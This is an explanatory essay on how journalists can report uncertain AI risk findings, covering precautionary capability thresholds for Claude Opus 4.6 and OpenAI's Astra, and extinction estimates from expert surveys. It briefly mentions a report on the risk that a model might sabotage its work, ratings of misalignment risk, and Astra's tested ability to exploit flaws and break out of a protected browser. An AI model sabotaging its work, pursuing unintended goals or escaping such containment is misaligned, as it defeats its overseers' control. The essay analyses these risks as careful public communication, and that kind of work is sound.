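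Adding a number helps, but its wording affects how people interpret it. Koehler (2001), in *When Are People Persuaded by DNA Match Statistics?*, found that a match was more persuasive when people read that an innocent suspect would have a 0.1 percent chance of matching than when they read that one in 1,000 people in Houston would also match. The statistics are equivalent, but the second version reminds readers that someone else might be the source. AI developers have no comparable population to count. The nearest equivalent would be a record of how often a model later proved to have crossed the threshold after developers said they "could not rule out" that it had.

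### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted in the system card that it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", meaning that it had little confidence in the margin by which the model fell short.

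The automated tests could no longer support the claim. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and the model scored 0.61. On another task, it made a piece of software run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether three months of improvements to the model's tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that they had misjudged the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, so in its final count none of the 16 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to after those improvements.

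METR agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but objected to this summary. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing. More importantly, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 15 could have thought the chance was 40 percent and still been counted as ruling it out. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent". It also pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result.

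Anthropic kept the model under ASL-3 and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy would have required the kind of argument made in this report if the model had crossed the threshold. The company took this precaution without classifying the model as having crossed it.

This was too subtle for most news coverage. NDTV emphasised the model's risky behaviour in tests and put Anthropic's remark about the threshold further down. The blogger thezvi did notice the survey. He thought the release was justified but wrote "Yikes" about the basis for it, and his post *Claude Opus 4.6* concludes that the system for making such decisions "has broken down". A plain version for lay readers would be: "Anthropic believes the model cannot replace a junior researcher. Its tests can no longer show this, so the company relied mostly on the opinions of 16 employees."

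### Astra between August and September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

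OpenAI cited "strong enough performance" in preliminary tests and the judgement of experts, but published no results. It had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies in further tests.

Coverage of OpenAI's Astra model varied in how clearly it conveyed that the risk was unconfirmed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, left "cannot rule out" to the summary beneath the headline, so a reader who saw only the headline would have thought the risk was established. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) included "potential" in the headline and explained that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags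 Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) had the clearest wording. It told readers that OpenAI was "no longer confident that the model is below its highest-risk category", which makes it clear that the company had previously been confident.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI planned to release the model soon, but to limit its most advanced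 hacking abilities at first to a small group of testers. Axios put this limit in its headline, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A reader of the August statement could reasonably have put the chance that OpenAI would declare Astra Critical at around one in two. Anyone who took "cannot rule out" to mean a remote possibility would have been badly surprised. The definition of Critical sets a high bar, and early results can mislead. But OpenAI had rated the previous model one level lower, and it now had strong test results and expert opinion that both supported a Critical rating. OpenAI also mentioned a precedent. In June 2025 it had warned that its models were approaching the "High" threshold in biology, when, as BGR reported, o3 was still below it. A month later it was treating ChatGPT agent as High.

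The same reader should have expected a delay but not a cancellation. OpenAI wrote in August that it was preparing safeguards for "a deployment of these capabilities", and its rules did not forbid such a release. Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar.

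The August statement was compatible with any outcome, so later events did not prove it right. OpenAI could truthfully have written the same sentence whether it thought the chance was 5 percent or 95 percent. If OpenAI had instead written "we think it more likely than not", the September finding would have counted in favour of that judgement, and a finding that Astra fell short would have counted against it.

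### What a complete statement contains

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a finding that testers could not rule out a danger. The table lists them, along with what OpenAI reported about each in its August statement.

| What the reader needs | OpenAI's statement of 7 August |
|---|---|
| Which danger | A full definition, in technical language |
| Why the tests left it open | Testing was still under way, with no further detail |
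| Which way the evidence leans | Towards danger ("strong enough performance"), but with no results |
| What the developer is doing meanwhile | A detailed list of security measures and pauses |
| What result would settle it | Not stated, though the definition gives some idea |

The first and fourth are the easiest for a developer to supply and the ones that make it look responsible. The third is the most useful to a lay reader, because it separates a worrying result from a mere possibility. If the evidence doesn't favor either conclusion, the writer should say so.

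The fifth shows readers what to look for next. Without it, a precautionary classification can last indefinitely, and nobody has to decide whether it was right. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it repeated its earlier sentence about "definitive evidence" word for word in the system card. A reader who compared the two documents could not tell from that sentence whether the evidence had strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

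ChatGPT agent's system card contains enough detail for a better version of its own statement:

"ChatGPT agent might be able to help a beginner create a biological weapon. We don't know, because we tested it with written questions and expert reviewers, not with beginners in a laboratory. The experts thought it would help people who already have laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills. The model made serious mistakes, but did somewhat better overall than our earlier models, which were already close to the level at which we add safeguards. We are therefore adding safeguards now, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and having experts review suspicious ones. A large trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model would help settle the question."

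This is about three times as long as the original. The sentence about the trial is an addition, since OpenAI did not say what would change its mind. An editor with room for only two sentences could write: "OpenAI does not know whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Experts thought it would mainly help people with laboratory experience, but the company is adding safeguards in case it helps beginners too."

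### Advertising or self-protection

A company that announces its product may be too powerful to release safely is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. How these announcements reached the public gives some support to the suspicion that they are advertisements. OpenAI gave its August statement to one news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows, and Anthropic gave TIME an exclusive on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also asked readers to take Astra's abilities on trust, a problem Zoha Imdad Ali pointed out in the headline of an article for the technology site TECHi, *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* (2026).

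OpenAI answered that the public and security experts should know about a possible shift in what models can do. Its actions are better evidence than its stated motive. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned users that extra checks might interrupt legitimate work. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A company that only wanted publicity could have gotten it with less disruption. The September results also came from OpenAI, but they were specific enough for others to test once they had access.

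The cost argument is weaker for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic told TIME that it did not want to affect customers and had aimed its safeguards narrowly at the worst misuses. That was a reasonable design, but it also gave the company an impressive announcement at little cost to its business. However, Kaplan volunteered that Anthropic didn't know whether the model was risky, which a company would not normally say in an advertisement.

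The opposite charge is that the phrase protects the company from blame. The developer can say that it warned everyone if the model does harm, and that it was careful if the model doesn't. Barak and Kaplan in effect reply that acting before the evidence is complete is responsible when a mistake could kill many people. The calculation with *p*, *L* and *C* supports their case for adding safeguards. But a developer that acts on a 5 percent chance can also tell people that the chance is about 5 percent, so the calculation doesn't justify being vague about the evidence.

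Outsiders often can't check whether the precaution is real, either. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, complains that OpenAI's standard for securing a High model is so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Anthropic promised to reconsider the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if further tests were reassuring, but it didn't say how reassuring they would have to be.

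Both charges can be partly true of the same sentence, because "cannot rule out" suggests great power without asserting it. But neither motive would make the danger less real, and a reader who dismissed the August statement as hype would have been wrong about Astra within a month. A journalist who suspects either motive can ask the developer which result raised the concern, how likely it thinks the danger is, and what finding would make it withdraw the classification.

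## Reporting widely spread estimates of catastrophe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, echoed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed an estimate of more than 10 percent for "this decade" to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". This presented one person's estimate as a group's and shortened the period from ten years to about four. The body of the article had both details right.

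### A judgement about something that has never happened

A weather service can check its 10 percent forecasts by looking back over thousands of them and seeing whether it rained about one time in ten. Nobody can do this for extinction caused by AI, which has never happened. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, which he may have good reasons for, rather than a measurement. It means he thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the one marked ball from a bag of ten.

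Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The two remarks are consistent if the number is a rough judgement. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" but left out the second remark.

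Later events may not show who was right, either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and others, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12 percent. If the century ends without a catastrophe, that outcome will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, because they gave it a 99.88 percent chance and the concerned group gave it 80 percent. Someone who was initially undecided between the two groups would then be just 56 percent sure that the sceptics had made the better estimate. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but by then it would be too late to use the information.

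### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

A range such as "0.1 to 20 percent" can describe one expert's uncertainty or a disagreement between two groups that have each settled on a figure. One expert's best guess probably lies somewhere inside the range, but when two groups disagree, the middle may be a figure that hardly anyone believes. The midpoint between the FRI groups' estimates is about 10 percent, which was neither group's answer.

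An average also hides how much experts disagree. If ten experts each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the average is 10 percent. The average is the same if five of them say 0.1 percent and five say 19.9 percent. Everyone on the first panel thinks the danger is substantial, while half of the second panel thinks it is close to negligible.

Readers who see only a range have to guess how likely each value in it is. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that some people assume every value is about equally likely, while others assume the middle values are the most likely. Adding a best estimate made people more likely to favor the middle. That helps when the range describes one careful estimate, but it would mislead readers when the range comes from two opposed camps. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) found that people's worldviews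 also affect which part of a range they think most likely, though less so when the correct interpretation is clear. Neither study used forecasts about AI, but someone who thinks fear of AI is absurd could easily take "0.1 to 20 percent" to mean 0.1 percent, and someone who is already frightened could take it to mean 20 percent.

A writer can prevent this by describing the groups: "FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of catastrophe this century at 1 in 5, and the sceptical group put it at about 1 in 800." The first sentence matters because FRI chose people who disagreed, so the spread doesn't show how common either view is.

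### Five headlines from one set of answers

The most widely quoted estimates come from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

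The survey question is broader than most headlines about it. It has no deadline, and "disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A report that "AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction" therefore misstates what the researchers were asked.

AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account on a Hungarian news site, reports 1,489 answers across three versions of the question, with a mean of 18.2 percent. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives their median as 10 percent. All the headlines in the table below are accurate.

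| Statistic | Headline |
|---|---|
| Mean: 18 percent | AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 18 percent on average |
| Median: 10 percent | Typical AI researcher sees a 10 percent risk |
| 51 percent gave at least 10 percent | Half of AI researchers see a risk of 10 percent or more |
| 26 percent gave at least 25 percent | One AI researcher in four sees a risk of 25 percent or more |
| 49 percent gave less than 10 percent | Almost half of AI researchers put the risk below 10 percent |

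The mean is so much higher than the median because the most worried people pull it up. Suppose that researchers who answered below 10 percent averaged 3 percent, and those who answered from 10 up to 25 percent averaged 13 percent. The remaining quarter would then have to average about 52 percent to produce a mean of 18.2 percent, and their answers would account for about three-quarters of that mean. In the invented survey of ten researchers whose answers ran from 0.1 to 80 percent, the mean would drop from 22 to 16 percent if the most worried person said 20 percent instead of 80, but the median would stay at 7.5 percent.

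Reporters sometimes confuse the mean and the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives 5 percent as "the mean prediction" in the 2023 survey, but that was the median. The mean was more than three times as high.

The median can also exaggerate a change between two years. It rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, which could lead to the headline "AI researchers' fears double in a year". But people tend to answer in round numbers. If few answers lie between 5 and 10, the median jumps from one to the other when the share of people who say 10 or more passes one half, for example by rising from 48 to 51 percent. The mean for the same question rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, an increase of about an eighth, so opinion probably changed by much less than a doubling.

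Round numbers also make exact wording important. In the latest survey, half of researchers gave at least 10 percent, but it would be false to write "more than 10 percent" because that excludes everyone who answered exactly 10.

### What the question and the sample do to the answer

AI Impacts randomly gives some respondents different question wordings to measure how much the wording matters, according to its page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the journal version of the 2023 survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Campaigners on opposite sides could therefore cite the same paper for "a majority of AI researchers" and for "little more than a third".

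Wording has an even larger effect on when researchers expect advanced AI. According to Portfolio, the 2024 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and AI Impacts doesn't fully know why the answers are 56 years apart. If researchers are this sensitive to wording on a subject close to their own work, their answers about extinction are probably not very stable either.

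The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. If the other 90 percent would have given an average of 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 6 percent instead of 18. If they would have answered like those who replied, it would still be 18 percent. Nobody knows which is closer. People who are worried about AI may be more eager to answer such a survey, but so may people who are excited about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now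 publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts argues that people underestimate how robust the surveys are because of various misunderstandings.

Other samples are much less representative of the field. The paper on the Harvard event reports that audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before a public discussion of existential risk. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold these views, but they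 don't show how many do.

The estimates also don't show what the researchers want done. When the 2024 survey asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. A legislator therefore can't assume that a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent supports a pause.

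### Panels of forecasters

FRI asks the same questions of subject experts and of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants made forecasts, discussed the questions and tried to persuade one another. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, FRI's Karger says the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent. These figures cover every cause, so it would be wrong to attribute all 6 percent to AI.

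It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. The experts know more about the dangers, but 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

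Since then the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years, and how that chance would depend on the speed of AI progress. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

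| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The easiest mistake for a journalist would be to report the 10 percent without the "if". A forecaster who thought there was one chance in four of rapid progress, and otherwise expected the slow scenario, would put the overall chance by 2100 at 4 percent:

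0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The size of the event matters at least as much as the speed of progress. FRI asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and members of the public 35 percent. "Experts think an AI disaster is likely" and "Experts think an AI catastrophe is unlikely" are therefore both fair summaries of the survey, and readers need the number of deaths to see that they don't conflict.

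NDTV's article shows how easily such details disappear. It covers a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, 272 experts rated 24 separate risks in late 2025. They thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of these each had a more than 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe within about five years. Catastrophe here meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. NDTV merged the 18 judgements into one "10 per cent chance" that AI would cause catastrophic harm. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be at least

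1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts' ratings don't imply a figure that high. But the overall chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single risk. NDTV also presented the result as less alarming than Hinton's estimate, although Hinton was talking about human extinction and the Delphi experts were talking about a threshold that a large financial loss could meet.

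### Percentages and odds

In research published in 2023, FRI found that the format of a question can change the answer. Members of the public gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for the chance as "1 in X", a 750,000-fold difference.

Most people probably had no figure in mind and took a cue from the format, rather than holding two such different beliefs. Someone asked for a percentage may think of 1, 5 or 10 as small, while "1 in X" brings to mind lotteries and lightning. The comparison can't show which answer is closer to what people really think, but it suggests that journalists should be very cautious about reporting what "the public believes" about the risk. Trained forecasters may be less affected, but the AI Impacts surveys also collect numerical estimates of something nobody can count, so the format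 probably makes some difference there too.

These people were producing numbers rather than reading them. Readers' main difficulty with "1 in X" figures is comparing them. Odds of 1 in 1,250 are lower than 1 in 100, even though 1,250 is the larger number. Figures that share a denominator are easier to compare, so the experts' estimates for 2030 could be written as "8 in 10,000 if progress is slow and 100 in 10,000 if it is rapid".

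### Words without numbers

Writers who distrust numbers often use words instead. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses phrases from a published scale, where "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10 percent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how the public in 24 countries understands these phrases. People generally took them to mean chances closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the text gave the numerical range beside the phrase.

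The same could happen with AI, though the study covered only statements about the climate. The scale is also too coarse for catastrophic outcomes, because "very unlikely" covers both 0.08 percent and 9 percent. A government might reasonably ignore the first risk and spend a fortune to reduce the second.

Anthropic, for example, rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can tell from these labels that the later model was rated riskier, but not how large either risk is. The labels would fit a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. A reader who applied the IPCC's scale might conclude that "very low" allows a chance of up to 10 percent, which is presumably not what Anthropic meant.

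A developer that can't defend an exact number could still give an upper limit beside a word like "low", such as "low, by which we mean below 1 in 1,000". METR similarly asked Anthropic to add "below 1 percent" to its staff survey. If the developer can't defend even a limit, readers would learn more if it said so than if it just used the word "low".

### Whether to publish numbers at all

Critics object that these estimates make guesses look like science. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* remarks that the numbers "sounded precise" although there was little detail about how AI would kill everyone. It quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

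Khlaaf's objection is strong against a single estimate of extinction by 2100, since a century of survival would be only slight evidence for a sceptic's estimate over a pessimist's. It is weaker against forecasts of nearer events. FRI's panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and anyone will be able to check whether that happens. With enough such questions, FRI can see whether things its experts call 50 percent likely happen about half the time. A good record would be a reason to listen to those experts, though not proof that their forecasts for 2100 are reliable.

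Repetition is also a danger, because people can anchor their own estimates to a number they hear often. In September 2026 readers saw "10 percent" repeatedly, and could have concluded that several independent methods had produced it.

| Source of the 10 percent | What it was an estimate of |
|---|---|
| Hubinger ("greater than") | Human extinction within a decade |
| Hinton ("not an unreasonable estimate") | AI killing all humans within a decade |
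| AI Impacts survey (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline |
| FRI panel (median expert) | Over 10 percent of people dead, by 2100, if progress is rapid |
| Delphi study, as NDTV reported it | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years |

These estimates are for different events over different periods. If the probabilities were the same, that would be a coincidence, or a sign that people tend to choose 10 percent when they have no way to calculate an answer.

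The case for publishing numbers is that readers who get none will guess their own. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though the odds are worryingly high. This is honest, and clearer than many longer explanations. But "probably not" could mean a 0.1 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, so the article also gives FRI's figures.

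Readers who are given the numbers, and not only told that "experts disagree", can also see where people who disagree could support the same policy. The same weighing of costs that can justify a precautionary classification implies that FRI's concerned group should accept any measure that would prevent the catastrophe for less than a quarter of the loss. The sceptics, at 0.12 percent, should accept one that costs less than about 1/830 of it. Even 1/830 of the loss from an existential catastrophe is a lot of money, so both groups have reason to support cheap precautions.

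Official reports have tended to avoid giving overall probabilities of catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns in its introduction of severe and possibly irreversible harms, but says of their likelihood only that "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." A legislator can't tell from this whether the experts' estimates range from 1 to 2 percent or from 0.1 to 50 percent.

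The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues draws on research by FRI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. Its executive summary describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030, in which progress slows down, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically. The summary calls all three plausible but gives none of them a probability. This avoids false precision and tells legislators what to prepare for, but some readers will assume that three "plausible" paths are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues also want institutions to act in proportion to the likelihood of each risk, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

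On balance, these estimates are worth publishing if they come from a group and the writer shows how widely the answers vary. A single person's estimate is weaker evidence and mainly shows what that person believes. Any figure needs the event, the deadline and the people who gave it in the same sentence, or as near as possible, because the Los Angeles Times' summary and NDTV got those details wrong.

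### One survey result for lay readers

The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 could become the following paragraph:

"In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would one day wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. Of the nearly 1,500 who answered, about half put the chance below 10 in 100, and a quarter put it at 25 in 100 or higher. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, not measurements, and researchers answer differently when the question changes slightly. About nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so the views of the field as a whole could be different. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't measure how great the danger is."

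The paragraph gives shares instead of the mean and median because shares show the spread and readers can understand them without knowing statistics. It dates the answers because they were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had changed a great deal since. The description of the question keeps "permanently take away people's control". An editor may want to shorten this to "wipe out humanity", but that would leave out one of the two outcomes the survey asked about.

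An editor with room for only one sentence can still report the spread of answers and what the survey asked: "In a 2024 survey, about half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 10 percent or more, and the rest put it lower."

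## Wording the summary and keeping its caveats in the news

A careful summary of an inconclusive finding helps only if readers understand it as intended. The experiments below tested whether they do, using findings from medicine, economics and social science, not AI safety. Better wording usually helps, but it can still leave most readers with the wrong idea.

### What plain words achieve

The test closest to this problem used a real trial, which provided weak evidence that wearing glasses might slightly reduce the chance of catching COVID-19. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested six summaries of that evidence on 543 adults in the United States and 452 in Norway, each of whom received one. Two summaries described the certainty of the evidence in plain words, such as "not very confident".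 Two used the standard phrases of GRADE, a system medical researchers use to grade evidence, and two didn't mention certainty. One summary in each pair also gave the margin of error, or confidence interval.

Participants then chose one of four answers to say how sure they were about the effect of glasses. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The table shows how many chose it.

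| How the summary described certainty | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| Plain words | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| GRADE phrases | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |

Without a margin of error, plain words raised correct answers by 16 percentage points in the US, with a confidence interval from 4 to 29. In Norway the gain was 10 points, with an interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 26. Together, the two trials favour plain words. GRADE phrases may have helped Americans and made no visible difference to Norwegians, so their overall effect is uncertain.

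Even with the best American version, only 37 percent of readers answered correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Most of the mistakes in the US came from too much confidence. Across all six versions, 57 percent of Americans were surer than the evidence justified and 16 percent were less sure, compared with 30 and 25 percent in Norway.

Plain words conveyed a simpler point much better. The share of Americans who agreed that "not enough is known to be sure" rose from 67 to 89 percent. In Norway, 81 percent agreed without any help. Telling readers that a finding is uncertain seems to be easier than telling them how uncertain it is.

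Showing the margin of error had mixed effects. When Holst and colleagues showed it, 27 percent of participants in each country picked the statement that matched it, compared with 2 percent of those who hadn't seen it. But nearly three-quarters of those who saw it misunderstood it. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of showing the margin, because people who hadn't seen it should have answered "don't know". Fewer than 5 percent of them did, and the rest guessed.

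Adding the margin to plain words also made readers worse at judging the evidence as a whole, because more of them called it "very unsure". The researchers suggest that the effect of glasses was already small and that the margin gave readers a second reason for doubt. A report on an AI trial still needs the upper end of the interval, since it shows how bad the danger could be. But these results are a reason to put it in a sentence about people instead of adding "95% CI" and two numbers.

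Doubt also affected what readers said they would do. Of the Americans who read nothing about certainty, 36 percent said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of infections. Stating the uncertainty both in plain words and as a margin of error lowered that share by about 20 points. This was reasonable because the benefit of glasses was in doubt. When a danger is uncertain, the same response could lead people to conclude that precautions are unnecessary, so a summary should also describe what the developer is doing in the meantime.

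### Caveats that change little

Softer verbs may do almost nothing to convey uncertainty. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, asked more than 1,600 German adults to imagine they had tinnitus and gave each one of eight texts about an invented drug called Oroxil. One text read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", and another read "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". The other six kept the softer sentence and added a call for more research or up to three specific reasons for doubt, such as small studies or a company that had not published all its results.

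When the text used "show" and "can", 15 percent of readers thought the drug's benefit was proven, compared with 11 percent when it used "indicate" and "may", a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, about half thought the drug might possibly help. Only the text with all three reasons for doubt stood out, with 37 percent of its readers calling the benefit unclear, compared with 29 percent of those who read two reasons. Even that result was barely significant, and three reasons did not clearly do better than one. People's willingness to take the drug hardly changed.

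All these texts described the benefit first and the doubts last. Büchter and colleagues think this order may explain why the doubts had so little effect, since other psychological research suggests that a warning works better before a claim than after it. They propose opening with the quality of the evidence, though they did not test this. If the evidence is very weak, they suggest calling the effect unclear instead of presenting it and then qualifying it. For an AI trial, that would mean writing "It is unclear whether the model helps beginners" before giving any difference between the groups.

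Explaining what an uncertainty means for readers appears to affect them more than just stating it. Büchter and colleagues cite a trial of drug information boxes in which such explanations changed people's choice of drug by 12 and 19 percentage points. Testing a text on readers before publishing it may also help. Holst and colleagues describe a trial that compared the official instructions for a home COVID-19 test with a redesigned, pretested version. In cases where people should have quarantined, 33 percent of those with the official instructions failed to do so, compared with 14 percent of those with the redesigned version.

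Writers can also be so careful that they give no message. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Banić, Fidahić and colleagues, 2022) classified 4,360 Cochrane summaries written for the public and found that 80 percent had no conclusive message. (The figure appears to leave out another 10 percent, for which the reviewers had found no suitable studies.) In 30 percent, the writers gave no opinion on whether the treatment worked, and in another 23 percent the conclusion was unclear. A typical summary required almost 15 years of education to read easily.

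Banić and colleagues accept inconclusive results, since good reviews often end that way, but they fault summaries that leave the reader without a concluding statement. An inconclusive result can be stated clearly in eight words: "The studies cannot show whether this treatment works." Summaries with an unclear conclusion were also longer, with a median of 369 words, compared with 208 for those with a firm negative conclusion.

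### Adding a note or rewriting the claim

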